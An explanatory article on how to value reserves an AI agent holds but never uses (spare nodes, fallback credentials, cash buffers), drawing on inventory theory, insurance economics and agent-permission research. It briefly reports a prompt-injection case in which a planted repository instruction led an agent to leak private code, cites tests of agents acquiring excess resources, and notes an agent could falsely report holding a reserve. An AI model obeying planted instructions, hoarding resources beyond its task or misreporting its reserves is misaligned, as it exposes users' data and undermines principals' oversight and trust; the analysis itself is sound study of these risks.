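# Insurance and option value of resources an AI agent holds but never uses

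## What it means for an AI agent to hold a resource it never uses

A reserve is a resource kept for a possible need, beyond what a task requires if it goes as expected. Examples include a hospital's backup generator and the money a household sets aside in case the boiler breaks. Economics and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run systems such as warehouses, fleets and power grids) have well-developed methods for valuing reserves, including those that are never used. An AI agent may also hold reserves, such as a second machine, a spare password or an unspent part of its budget, and finish its task without using any of them. Whoever reviews the task afterwards has to decide whether the agent prepared sensibly or took more than it should have.

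The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that works toward a task objective in a loop, observing its environment, keeping track of the current state, deciding on a next step, acting, and adjusting to the result. A script that performs the same steps whatever happens does not qualify. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the usual agent as a large language model with tools, credentials and an objective.

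The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The immediate request can come from another AI agent, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) includes in its definition of a user. Even then, the principal is the party further up the chain that pays for the reserve and bears the loss if things go wrong.

### A spare node, a fallback credential and a cash buffer

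Training a large language model links many servers, called nodes, so tightly that one failed GPU (the processor that does the arithmetic) forces the whole job to restart. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model with 65 billion parameters on a pool of 60 nodes, with four more kept outside the pool as backups. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, so the team used the backups regularly.

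*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a more calculated approach. ByteDance's engineers estimate each machine's daily failure rate from past data, model how many machines might fail together, and keep enough standbys to cover the 99th percentile of simultaneous failures. This rule gives two standbys for a job on 128 machines and four for a job on 1,024. The standbys wait in a low-power sleep, and the engineers accept some idle GPUs in exchange for quick restarts. Four backups for 60 nodes is a much higher ratio than four for 1,024, but the ratio alone does not show which team was more prudent, because ByteDance refills its pool as standbys go into service, which lets a small pool cover more failures.

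One idle machine can be very valuable where failures are routine. *TrainMover* (2024) estimates that in a cluster of 32,000 GPUs, a single standby that cuts recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds would bring the same benefit as about 2,400 extra GPUs, assuming that speed grows in proportion to their number. A short job on a handful of machines may well finish before anything breaks, leaving its spare node unused. Human engineers made the decisions in these examples, but an agent that launches jobs on rented machines faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

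A fallback credential is a second password, key or token that the agent keeps in case the first stops working. Organisations already keep such credentials for their human administrators. Microsoft advises customers of Entra, its identity service, to create two or more emergency accounts and to use them only when the normal administrator accounts cannot be used. Ideally nobody ever signs in to them, but they carry some of the organisation's highest privileges, which makes them among the most dangerous things it owns.

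An agent's credentials carry the same danger. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one repository on GitHub, a site for hosting code. The task needs two read-only tools, but a broad access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for every repository its user can reach. In one reported attack, a malicious instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Storing the token took almost no resources, but holding it exposed the user to a serious loss. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however clever the agent is.

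Cash is the most familiar reserve, and agents can already spend it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries out trades directly, where a chatbot could only advise on them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, adds a reason for an agent to keep some money back. An agent needs computing power to run, so its resources set a hard limit on what it can pursue, whether or not it cares about its own survival. An agent with $500 to arrange a delivery might plan to spend $440 and keep $60 in case the courier's price rises. If the price holds, the agent returns the $60 at the end, and the buffer has cost the principal whatever they could have done with that money in the meantime.

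### Why developers count unused holdings

Resources help with most objectives, and a simple result in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point exact. Suppose that an agent can choose among a set of plans Π₁, and that a new resource enlarges the set to Π₂, which still contains every plan in Π₁. Write V for the value of a plan and sup for the best value attainable. If the old plans remain available, keep their values and cost nothing extra, then

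sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁.

An agent can ignore any plans that a new resource makes possible, so having the resource cannot make its best plan worse. This holds only if we set aside the drawbacks of acquiring the resource, which takes time, changes the environment and can provoke a response from others. An agent that ignored these drawbacks would never have a reason to decline a resource, whatever its goal. A developer who fears that an agent will ignore them has good reason to discourage needless acquisition.

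The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that an agent's capabilities should be limited to the minimum its current task and context require, and should change as the task does. Some developers have also written rules on resource acquisition for their own models. Enforcing any such standard requires measuring excess, and unused holdings are the easiest sign of it to count. A reviewer lists what the agent held and subtracts what it used. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities (accounts for people or software) used only 1% of their permissions. Most of the other 99% were probably not kept as a deliberate reserve, but subtraction cannot identify the few that somebody may have kept for a good reason.

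Researchers have mostly built some form of this subtraction into their tests of agents. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server and measured the gap between the resources an agent acquired and what it needed to succeed. A fallback the agent acquired but did not need counts towards this gap by definition, however good the reason for acquiring it. The language model that graded the transcripts tended to be too strict about extra actions, and human reviewers overturned 11 of its 51 positive verdicts. After correction, the gap was rarely large enough to matter, and the share of tasks with power-seeking behaviour ranged from zero to about 5.6% depending on the model.

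*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts one unit for every step that each unnecessary permission stays within the agent's reach. It separates permissions that the agent kept after their last use from permissions that the task never required. Across 12 workflows, an agent with full access accumulated an average of 91.33 units of the never-required kind. Each workflow runs through four to seven fixed steps, with no retries or branches. This design suits the paper's purpose of tracking how long permissions remain available, but because no step can fail, a fallback is never useful and can only be counted as excess.

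Other scoring rules are slightly more lenient. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) grades an agent's permission requests by how necessary they were. Required requests carry no penalty, and the penalty increases from "plausible" to "unnecessary" to "forbidden" requests. A request for a sensible fallback would probably count as plausible and lose a few points. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) trains a small model with a reward that falls when its actions exercise more authority than the task's "sufficient-authority envelope" allows. In the best of three training runs, the share of test episodes with excess authority dropped from 4.56% to 0.79%. Because the penalty applies only to authority the agent exercises, a spare permission it never uses incurs no penalty. That seems to me the better approach when the spare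 is harmless to hold, but the worse one when holding it is itself a risk, as with the GitHub token.

### Three ways for a reserve to go unused

An agent draws on a reserve when it uses the reserve for the need it was held to meet. A contingency is an uncertain event in which the reserve would be useful, such as a node crashing or a password expiring. When a log contains no record of the agent drawing on its reserve, at least three different histories could explain this.

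Most often, a reserve goes unused because the event it guarded against did not occur. For example, no node crashed, the main password kept working, or the courier's price stayed the same. This is common because people usually keep reserves against events that are unlikely in any one task. It is also the case where it is most tempting to conclude that an unused resource was unneeded.

Sometimes a reserve goes unused because the contingency occurred but a remedy that took fewer resources handled it. Training systems regularly save copies of a model's state, called checkpoints, and can reload the latest one after a crash. *Leto* (2026) describes a way to recover on the surviving hardware, without a spare node. Such substitutes lower a reserve's value, though seldom to zero, because the reserve prevents only the extra loss that the next-best remedy would leave. For a job on 131,072 GPUs, earlier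 work projects a failure every 0.23 hours on average, and *Leto* calculates that a recovery of 88 seconds each time would consume roughly 10.6% of the running time. At that scale, a faster remedy would be worth extra resources even with checkpoints.

In the remaining history, the contingency occurred and the reserve was no help. The reserve may have been broken or busy, or the agent may have forgotten about it. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 nodes that ran jobs on 60 of them, nominally leaving three spares. In practice, operators often kept troublesome nodes out of the large jobs by running small jobs on them, and these nodes took up the spare places. Over 224 training sessions in 73 days, the set of nodes in the large jobs hardly changed. The cluster therefore mostly lacked the safety margin that a count of its spares would suggest.

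A reviewer cannot tell these histories apart using only a log of draws. The reviewer also needs a record of what went wrong, when, and what the agent did about it.

### Judging a reserve before and after the fact

An agent's decision to acquire a reserve can be judged *ex ante*, by what the agent knew at the time, or *ex post*, by what then happened. The two judgements can differ without either being wrong. A homeowner whose house did not burn down would have been richer without fire insurance, but few people would conclude that the policy was a mistake. An agent has to choose ex ante because it has only the information available at the time, whereas a test of what it turned out to need judges that choice ex post.

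Holding cost is everything that anyone gives up because the agent keeps the reserve, whether or not the agent draws on it. It can fall on other people, such as a colleague who can't use the user's spare node, or customers whose data a stolen credential would expose. Good design can reduce it. For example, *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, models spare servers that run other jobs while they wait. Parkinson and colleagues use the same term for authority that an agent holds without using. They propose showing the agent this holding cost as a running charge, so that it can hand a permission back early. Administrators set the charge, which isn't meant to estimate the likely damage, and the researchers have not yet tested whether agents respond to it.

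A hedge is a reserve whose value, judged before the agent knows whether it will need it, exceeds its holding cost. A hoard is whatever the agent holds beyond the point where another unit is worth its holding cost, or keeps after the reason for holding it has lapsed. Because each additional unit is judged separately, the same pile can contain both. For example, two spare nodes may be a hedge and a third the beginning of a hoard. A fallback password can be a hedge while the task runs and a hoard an hour after it ends. Under both definitions, it doesn't matter whether the agent ever used the reserve.

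The ex ante worth of a reserve, net of its cost, comes from four terms:

net value = expected loss avoided + insurance value + option value − holding cost

Expected loss avoided is the probability of the contingency multiplied by the loss that the reserve would prevent. Insurance value is the additional amount that a risk-averse party, someone who dislikes uncertainty for its own sake, would pay for the reserve. The principal's risk aversion determines this amount because the principal bears the loss. Option value is the extra value of being able to choose after new information arrives, which environmental economists call quasi-option value. It includes only what this freedom to choose adds to the first two terms, so that the sum does not count the same benefit twice. For a single-purpose spare held for a principal who does not mind risk, insurance value and option value are both zero, so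 only expected loss avoided needs to be compared with holding cost.

### The running example

The rest of the argument uses an invented example. An agent is about to run a computing job for its principal. There is a 5% chance that a node will fail during the job, which would cost the principal $2,000 in lost work and delay. Before the job starts, the agent can reserve a spare node for $40, which the principal pays whether or not the agent uses the spare.

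The simplest form of the example assumes that at most one node fails, that the spare always works, and that it prevents the whole loss. It also assumes that the agent knows the 5% figure is correct, that there are no checkpoints or other cheaper remedies, that the spare has no second use, and that the principal cares only about average cost. Most of these assumptions are false for real clusters. The agent has to decide whether to spend the $40 before the job begins, and the spare will most likely be billed without being used.

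## Expected value: how large a reserve should be and how often it will sit idle

A reserve's value is the best expected result with it minus the best expected result without it, all else being equal. An expected result is the average of all possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The agent in the running example uses this value to decide whether to reserve the spare node.

Without the spare, the principal's expected loss is 5% of $2,000, or $100. With a spare that always works, the principal pays $40 and loses nothing else. On average, the spare leaves the principal better off by

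0.05 × $2,000 − $40 = $60 per job.

The gain falls to zero if the failure rate drops to 2% ($40 / $2,000), or if the rate stays at 5% and the loss drops to $800.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses the same comparison to measure what a stored resource contributes to a computer system. To value a chess engine's book of opening moves, a researcher would remove the book and leave the engine, the position and the required quality of play unchanged. The work of compiling the book is counted separately. If the engine can play equally well from a second copy, removing the first loses nothing, even if the engine consulted it in every game. A log of an agent using a reserve therefore doesn't prove that the reserve was valuable.

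To value a reserve, the agent should compare it with the best result available without one, including any cheaper remedy such as a checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* reports restarting from the latest checkpoint each time a spare node was swapped in, so the spare's value came only from the shorter wait for a working machine. Suppose a free checkpoint in the running example would save $1,300 of the $2,000. The spare would then prevent a loss of $700, which is worth $35 on average, so the agent should not pay $40 for it.

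### A correct hedge often has nothing to show

Now suppose the agent runs 20 such jobs and reserves a spare for each, at a total cost of $800. If failures in different jobs are independent, the chance that no node fails in any of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If 100 agents each followed this policy for 20 jobs, about 36 of them would spend $800 and never use a spare. The other 64 or so would have at least one failure, and one failure is enough to put the principal $1,200 ahead. Holding a spare was the right decision for all 100. The chance that an agent has used a spare passes 50% at 14 jobs and 95% at 59.

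A more valuable reserve may go unused for even longer. Suppose the failure rate is only 0.1%, but a failure would cost $200,000. Before its $40 cost, the spare is now worth $200 per job, twice as much as in the running example. Yet there is a 98% chance that the agent won't need it in 20 jobs. How often an agent draws on a reserve depends only on how likely the contingency is, while the reserve's value also depends on the size of the loss.

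### When to stop adding units

The same comparison applies to each additional unit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that at least one node fails and a 1% chance that at least two do. Each failure costs $2,000, and each spare prevents one such loss. The first spare is still worth $100. The second helps only if at least two nodes fail, so it is worth 0.01 × $2,000, or $20. That is less than its $40 cost, so the agent should reserve only one spare.

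The second spare makes the principal $20 worse off on average, but a reviewer who checked only the total would approve both, because together they cost $80 and prevent an expected loss of $120. The definition of a hoard therefore applies to each unit. The agent should keep adding units as long as the next one's expected benefit exceeds its holding cost.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, derived this condition for a stock of goods, setting the cost of the last unit equal to the expected utility it adds. They noted that inventories can also include reserves of manpower and "stand-by devices", so their theory applies naturally to a spare node.

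Stopping at the first unprofitable unit works only if each unit is worth no more than the one before. Suppose two nodes share a power supply with a 5% chance of failing, and the job loses $2,000 unless the agent can replace both. One spare is worthless, but two are worth $100 and cost $80. An agent that considered one spare at a time would reserve none. When units are useful only together, the agent has to compare total quantities. Arrow and colleagues describe a similar problem when the penalty for running out is the same however large the shortfall. In one of their examples, two stock levels satisfy the marginal condition, but only one is optimal.

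### The newsvendor rule

Reserves such as cash or computing hours come in many small units. Operations researchers use a formula called the newsvendor rule to decide how many to hold without working through the units one at a time. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come, loses sales if there are too few papers and throws the extras away at night. The economist Francis Edgeworth studied an early version of this problem in 1888, when he calculated how much cash a bank should keep to meet its depositors' withdrawals.

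Let D be the number of units that turn out to be necessary, and let F(q) be the probability that D is at most q. Write b for the cost of being one unit short, and h for the cost of one unit left over. Suppose the agent already holds q units and is considering one more. With probability 1 − F(q), the extra unit is necessary and saves b. With probability F(q), it is left over and costs h. The agent should therefore add the unit if

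b × (1 − F(q)) > h × F(q),

which rearranges to

F(q) < b / (b + h).

The agent keeps adding units while this holds, and stops at the smallest q for which F(q) is at least b / (b + h). *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the same result for demand in whole units. The fraction b / (b + h) is called the critical ratio or critical fractile. A ratio of 0.9, for example, means the agent stocks enough to meet demand in full in 90% of periods.

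The shortage cost b is the loss from a shortage minus what the missing unit would have cost. In the running example, an agent without a spare loses $2,000 when a node fails but has saved the $40 rental, so b is $1,960. An unused spare costs $40, so h is $40. The critical ratio is $1,960 / $2,000, or 98%, and the remaining 2% is the break-even failure rate from the original calculation. With no spare, the agent is covered in 95% of jobs, which is below the 98% target. If there is a 1% chance of two failures, one spare raises coverage to 99%, so the agent stops at one, as it did when it compared the spares one by one.

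MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* works through a gift shop's order of Christmas ornaments. The shop pays $55 for each ornament, sells it for $80 before Christmas and sells any leftovers for $40 in January. Being one short costs $25 and having one left over costs $15, so the shop should order the smallest number that covers demand at least 62.5% of the time (the critical ratio, 25/40). The shop expects to sell five ornaments with probability 20%, six with 25%, seven with 30% and eight with 25%. Six ornaments cover demand 45% of the time and seven cover it 75%, so the shop should order seven. Its expected profit is then $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight. There is still a 45% chance that at least one ornament is left after Christmas.

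Reserves against serious losses have much higher critical ratios. If a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, then

b / (b + h) = 19 / 20 = 95%,

and the agent should hold enough to cover the 95th percentile of demand. When units are small, the principal needs the last one in only 5% of periods. The other 95% of the time it sits idle, and an agent that cut its holdings to avoid this would make the principal worse off on average. Idleness is part of the design of a well-sized reserve. People seem to find this hard to accept: in experiments they tend to order too close to average demand, and researchers have since tried newsvendor problems on language models.

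Engineers often choose the percentile directly, without calculating it from costs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* justifies a 99th-percentile pool of standby machines as enough for most situations. A newsvendor would choose the same percentile if each missing unit cost 99 times as much as each unsold one. The comparison is approximate because ByteDance's losses don't rise in proportion to the shortage. When the pool runs out, training waits until every replacement machine is ready, so being three machines short may delay it little more than being one short. If any shortage caused the same loss, one more standby would help only when the number of failures exactly matched the enlarged pool. A given penalty would then justify fewer standbys than if it applied to each missing machine.

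A smaller surplus cost also raises the critical ratio. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to avoid paying for idle standbys during reinforcement learning, in which some machines generate sample answers and others update the model. If an updating machine fails, the system replaces it with one of the generating machines. Because the reserve machines generate answers until they are needed, h is close to zero, and the cost arises mainly after a failure, when fewer machines are left to generate answers. The scheme requires identical machines in the same data centre, and it does not work when generation and updating run in strict lockstep.

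An agent with a fixed budget may have to divide it among several reserves. The MIT notes describe a newsstand that would like to order a total of 241 copies of three journals with identical costs but has room for only 200. The best division gives each journal the same chance of running out, about 28%, because the last copy of each then brings the same expected benefit. Cutting each order by the same proportion would make those chances unequal, although the difference in copies is small. The most popular journal gets about 103 copies under the best division and 102 under the proportional cut. Similarly, an agent that divides $100 between spare computing time and a cash buffer should choose the amounts so that the last dollar in each does the same amount of good.

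### Reserves for many tasks ahead

A node rented for a job is worthless once the job finishes, but cash and credentials last longer. Arrow and colleagues also modelled stock that carries over from one period to the next, so that a surplus unit costs only its storage until somebody needs it. In the two-level policy they studied, the holder orders nothing until the stock falls to the lower level or below, then orders enough to restore it to the upper level. Waiting makes sense because each order has a fixed handling cost. An agent might manage its cash buffer this way, letting it fall to $20 before asking the principal to restore it to $60, because each request takes some of the principal's time.

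A lasting reserve may cost a lot to set up. Sunehag considers a resource that saves a certain amount on each of H future tasks, requires some upkeep on each, and has an initial cost. With everything measured in the same units, acquiring it is worthwhile if

H × (saving per task − upkeep per task) > initial cost.

The saving from a reserve on each job is the expected loss it avoids. Suppose an agent that now rents a spare for $40 per job could set up a permanent one for $300, with upkeep of $25 per job. If either spare avoids an expected loss of $100 per job, the permanent one saves the agent $75 each time and repays its setup cost after four jobs. But renting saves $60 per job with no setup cost, so the permanent spare does better only after 20 jobs. If the agent expects to run ten, it should keep renting, even though the permanent spare would more than repay its setup cost.

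A reserve that was worth acquiring may later stop being worth its upkeep. Sunehag gives the example of a resource that saves one unit of work on the first, second, fourth and eighth tasks, and so on, with the gap doubling each time. Over 1,024 tasks it saves 11 units, but if upkeep takes 0.02 units per task, keeping it uses more than 20. The agent should have dropped the resource after the 64th task, because the next use was another 64 tasks away and keeping it until then would take 1.28 units to save one. The work of acquiring the resource doesn't affect this decision because the agent has already done it.

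The agent can also let a reserve lapse and restore it later. Sunehag shows that maintaining a resource takes less expected work than restoring it only if

upkeep per task < probability of losing it × work to restore it.

Suppose that renewing a fallback credential takes an administrator five minutes per task. Without renewal, the credential has a 3% chance per task of lapsing, and replacing it takes an hour. Replacement therefore takes 1.8 minutes per task on average, so the agent should skip the renewal. This comparison assumes that the agent replaces a lapsed credential before the task begins. If it discovers the lapse only after the main password has stopped working, the lapse also causes the loss that the credential was there to prevent, and five minutes of renewal may be worthwhile.

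### What the calculation requires, and where it fails

The newsvendor calculation applies when the amount needed is random, the decision about how much to hold comes before that amount is known, and the economic consequences of having too much or too little are known (Porteus 2008, *The Newsvendor Problem*). The standard version also treats the probabilities as known, but an agent in a real cluster will usually have to estimate both the probabilities and the consequences.

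An inaccurate probability does no harm if it leads to the same decision as the accurate one. In the running example, the agent reserves the spare for any estimate above 2%, so it makes no difference whether it believes 5% or 15%. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) measures the harm from a wrong decision as regret, which is the expected cost of the chosen quantity minus the lowest possible expected cost. If the true failure rate is 5% and the agent believes it is 1%, it goes without the spare and the regret is $60. If the true rate is 1% and the agent believes it is 5%, it spends $40 on a spare worth $20, so the regret is only $20.

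Estimating the rate of a rare event takes a lot of data. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) covers the case where the decision-maker has only past samples of demand. Suppose the agent has seen 20 earlier jobs and treats the share that failed as the true failure rate. If at least one failed, it estimates a rate of 5% or more and reserves the spare. But if the true rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none failed, in which case it estimates a rate of zero and doesn't reserve the spare. The records may also understate how much the principal needed. In *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024), past data show sales rather than demand, so a shop that sold all ten of its newspapers cannot tell whether it could have sold 15. Similarly, a log of draws from a pool of two spares never shows more than two, even if four nodes failed.

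Failures with a common cause are harder to handle. The ByteDance engineers assume that machines fail independently, and they report that simultaneous failures on several nodes are extremely rare. The assumption seems reasonable for worn-out parts, but it would not cover a power fault with a 2% chance of disabling ten machines on any given day. That fault alone would put the true 99th percentile at ten machines or more, however reliable each machine was on its own. Past failure rates for individual machines would not reveal this risk.

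An agent also cannot assign a probability to a contingency it has not thought of. Sunehag makes a related point about computer routines: a routine that saves work on a known set of tasks may save none on a wider set. A reserve chosen from a list of anticipated failures could be useless when something else goes wrong. Leaving out unforeseen events can also make an agent undervalue a flexible reserve. A $60 cash buffer kept in case the courier's price rises would also pay for a replacement label or an unexpected customs fee, but the calculation omits those uses unless somebody listed them. Adding an arbitrary allowance for the unknown would be wrong, though, because an agent could justify any holding that way. Some unlisted events, such as the theft of a fallback credential, also make a reserve less worth holding.

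The losses from running out may be even harder to estimate than the probabilities. Arrow and colleagues acknowledge that planners outside a purely commercial organisation can estimate these losses only broadly. Some of the harm may also come later, as when disappointed customers take their business elsewhere. The estimate also has to cover the principal's losses as a whole, which an agent may struggle to estimate when other agents share the same resources. Arrow and colleagues discuss this problem for a branch that cannot see what the other branches of its organisation are doing. They propose that the organisation set internal prices that reflect what each resource is worth to the whole. If ten agents compete for three spare nodes, the price of a node should rise above its $40 rental to reflect what the other agents would lose without it.

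Arrow and colleagues also suggest checking an uncertain penalty by calculating the chance of running out that it implies. If demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit, a fixed penalty of 100 times a unit's cost implies running out about 0.3% of the time, and a penalty of ten times the cost implies about 5%. A planner who has no firm view on the penalty may still know that running out 5% of the time would be unacceptable. A reviewer can also work backward from a purchase to the penalty it implies. An agent that pays $40 for a second spare that has a 1% chance of being needed is acting as though the second failure would cost at least $4,000. The principal can judge whether that figure is plausible without waiting to see whether a second node fails.

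## Insurance value: what aversion to risk adds

The spare node in the running example is worth $100 to a principal who cares only about average cost. A principal who would lose most of their money if the node in use failed would probably pay more for the spare, and the extra amount is its insurance value.

Economists explain this extra willingness to pay with a utility function, which assigns each level of wealth a number for how good it is for the person. A risk-averse person's utility function is concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Losing $2,000 therefore lowers utility by more than gaining $2,000 raises it.

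### A cash balance and a $2,000 risk

Suppose the principal has a cash balance of $2,500 and logarithmic utility, so that a balance of w dollars has utility ln w. Without a spare, the principal has a 95% chance of keeping $2,500 and a 5% chance of ending with $500. The certainty equivalent, C, is the guaranteed balance that the principal would find exactly as good as this gamble:

ln C = 0.95 × ln 2,500 + 0.05 × ln 500.

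This gives C ≈ $2,307, so the principal would pay up to $193 to remove the risk. The expected loss accounts for $100 of that. The other $93 is the risk premium, which is the insurance value of a spare that always works. At a price of $40, the premium doesn't change the decision, because the expected loss alone justifies buying the spare. At $150, this principal should buy the spare only because of the premium.

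With a balance of $25,000, the principal would pay only $104, and the insurance value falls to about $4. The loss is now 8% of the balance instead of 80%, and the utility curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. For small risks, a standard approximation is

risk premium ≈ ½ × variance of the loss × (−u″/u′),

where u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of utility. The last term measures risk aversion, and for logarithmic utility it equals 1/w. The variance here is 190,000, so the formula gives $3.80 at a balance of $25,000. Doubling the balance would halve the premium. A large cash balance is itself a buffer, and it leaves little for other protection to add.

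A large principal therefore has little reason to insure against small task risks. If an agent working for a company with millions in the bank pays $150 for the spare, risk aversion can't justify the extra $50.

Many small risks can still add up to a large one if they share a cause. Suppose the principal with $25,000 runs ten jobs, each with a 5% chance of losing $2,000. If the jobs fail independently, the expected loss is $1,000 and removing all the risk is worth about $1,042, so the insurance value is still about $4 per job. If one fault would ruin all ten jobs, the principal has a 5% chance of losing $20,000. Removing that risk is worth about $1,933, and the insurance value is back to $93 per job.

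Who bears the loss also matters. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that when a public project spreads its risk over many people, the total cost of bearing that risk is close to zero. Richard Schmalensee objected that the benefits of government projects usually go to a small part of society, so the risk often isn't spread widely. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, review the exchange and consider the question unsettled. A company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its shareholders would barely notice a $2,000 loss, but a team with a fixed budget of $2,500 might have to cancel its other work.

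### Saving against a risk that remains

Unlike a spare node, which can remove a risk, a cash buffer only reduces the harm from a loss. Economists use the term precautionary saving for the extra saving people do because their future income is uncertain. Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) shows that risk aversion alone is not enough to produce it.

Suppose a principal has $2,000 to spend over this month and next, and another $1,000 will arrive next month. With logarithmic utility from each month's spending and no interest, the best plan is to spend $1,500 each month, which means saving $500 now. If next month's income is instead equally likely to be $500 or $1,500, the average is still $1,000, but the best amount to save rises to about $579, and the extra $79 is called precautionary saving.

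To see why, consider the condition for the best plan. A dollar should do as much good this month as it is expected to do next month:

u′(spending this month) = expected value of u′(spending next month).

With logarithmic utility, u′ is one divided by spending, so it rises steeply as spending falls. A bad month therefore raises the value of a saved dollar by more than a good month lowers it, and uncertainty makes saving more attractive. This happens whenever u′ is convex, meaning the third derivative, u‴, is positive. With quadratic utility, u′ is a straight line and u‴ is zero. A principal with quadratic utility would pay to remove the uncertainty but would still save $500 if that were impossible.

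*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1990) showed that the theory of precautionary saving has the same mathematical structure as the theory of risk aversion. Risk aversion determines what a principal would pay to remove a risk, and Kimball's measure of the saving motive, prudence, determines how much more they would save if the risk remained. Prudence is −u‴/u″, which is the formula for risk aversion with each derivative moved up by one. For logarithmic utility, prudence is two divided by spending, so it also falls as the principal becomes richer.

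Prudence alone doesn't set an upper limit on a buffer. Carroll (1992), in *The Buffer-Stock Theory of Saving*, modelled consumers who are prudent but also impatient, meaning they would borrow to spend more now if their future income were certain. Under plausible conditions, these opposing motives produce a target level of wealth. Consumers save when their wealth is below the target, because their fear of a bad year outweighs their impatience, and spend the excess when it is above the target, because their impatience is then stronger.

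Rare disasters strongly influence the target. In 12,380 yearly records from American households, Carroll found 81 cases (0.65%) in which income other than investment returns fell below a tenth of the household's average. In his simulations, changing the probability of such events had a major effect on saving, even when expected income stayed the same. An agent should likewise hold a larger cash buffer when a costly contingency becomes more likely, even if its expected income hasn't changed.

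*Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) derives the conditions under which a target buffer exists. Roughly, consumers must be impatient enough, given interest rates and expected income growth, that their wealth tends to shrink relative to income once it is large enough. For an agent, holding cost takes the place of impatience. If an agent treats the principal's idle money as free to hold, nothing in its calculation offsets the benefit of a slightly larger buffer, so it will keep accumulating.

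The evidence from households is mixed. *How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (1998) estimates that 39% to 46% of the wealth in an American sample exists because some groups face more income uncertainty than the most secure group. Italian surveys from 2002 and 2004, which asked people how much they held as a precaution, did not support the buffer-stock model. The model is still useful for calculating how large a buffer should be, whether or not households follow it.

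### When running out ends the task

Even a risk-neutral agent should be cautious if running out of money would end its task for good. Suppose an agent runs a small service that will earn its principal another $2,000, provided that the service's account never reaches zero. The account holds $200. The agent can take on a side job with an equal chance of gaining $300 or losing $200, which gives an average gain of $50. If the job goes badly, however, the service closes and the principal also loses the future earnings. The expected result is

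0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × ($200 + $2,000) = −$950,

so the agent should decline. With $400 in the account, a loss would leave $200 and the service would continue, so the agent should accept. The extra $200 is therefore worth $250 to the principal, because it also makes the side job worth taking.

Computer scientists study a version of this problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the learner has to stop permanently once its budget falls to zero or below, so a poor result from an unfamiliar option can also end its chance to try others. *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages* (2023) compares the learner to a stock trader who has to avoid bankruptcy while looking for good investments. A larger buffer allows more experiments, but if each option on its own would eventually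 exhaust the budget, so would any strategy for switching among them.

An agent should count the cost of ruin under expected loss avoided, because the cost of a failure includes the lost $2,000. Adding a premium for the danger of running out would count the same loss twice.

Running out also has to be permanent for the principal. If the principal could refill the account at a cost of $50 in time and trouble, losing on the side job would cost $250 in total. The expected gain would be $25, so the agent should accept the job. An agent that treats every empty account as permanent will hold too much whenever its principal can easily refill it.

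### Option demand: paying for a park one may never visit

Economists have also debated what people will pay to keep public facilities available. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, imagined a private park whose owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay but still loses money. By the usual test of efficiency, the park should close. Weisbrod objected that some people would pay to keep the option of visiting, even if they never went, and the owner has no way to charge them. He called this option demand and also applied it to hospitals and urban transport. He expected it to matter most for services that people need rarely and unpredictably, cannot store, and cannot cheaply restart after a closure.

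Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, found a flaw in the argument. If the owner charges visitors everything a visit is worth to them, visiting leaves them no better off than staying at home, so the right to visit on those terms is worth nothing. Zeckhauser thought the benefit came from sharing the cost in advance, so that nobody faces a large charge when the need arises.

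He illustrated this with a community of 100 people who have logarithmic utility, each with a $10,000 house and $10,000 in other wealth. One house burns down every year. A fire engine that would prevent the loss rents for $12,000 a year, which is more than the $10,000 that the owner of that house would pay to save it. But each resident would pay $138.15 in advance to avoid a 1% chance of losing $10,000, for a total of $13,815. If the only alternative is for victims to bear their own losses, the community should rent the engine.

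An insurance pool would be even cheaper than the engine, as long as running it cost less than $2,000. If everyone contributed $100 a year, the pool could pay for the burned house. But it would be useless if the only possible fire destroyed every house at once, because no neighbour would have escaped the loss. In that case, the community should rent the engine. Similarly, a principal can absorb scattered failures across many jobs for less than it would cost to prevent them, but if all the jobs fail together, there are no savings from the others to cover the loss.

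Zeckhauser also noted that people may value security for its own sake. He credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the example of a seriously ill man who asks his wife to buy him life insurance. If no insurer will accept him, she can still give him peace of mind by pretending that one did. A spare node gives a principal this peace of mind only if they know about it, and an agent could create the same feeling by falsely reporting that it had one. A principal's peace of mind is therefore poor evidence that a reserve exists or works.

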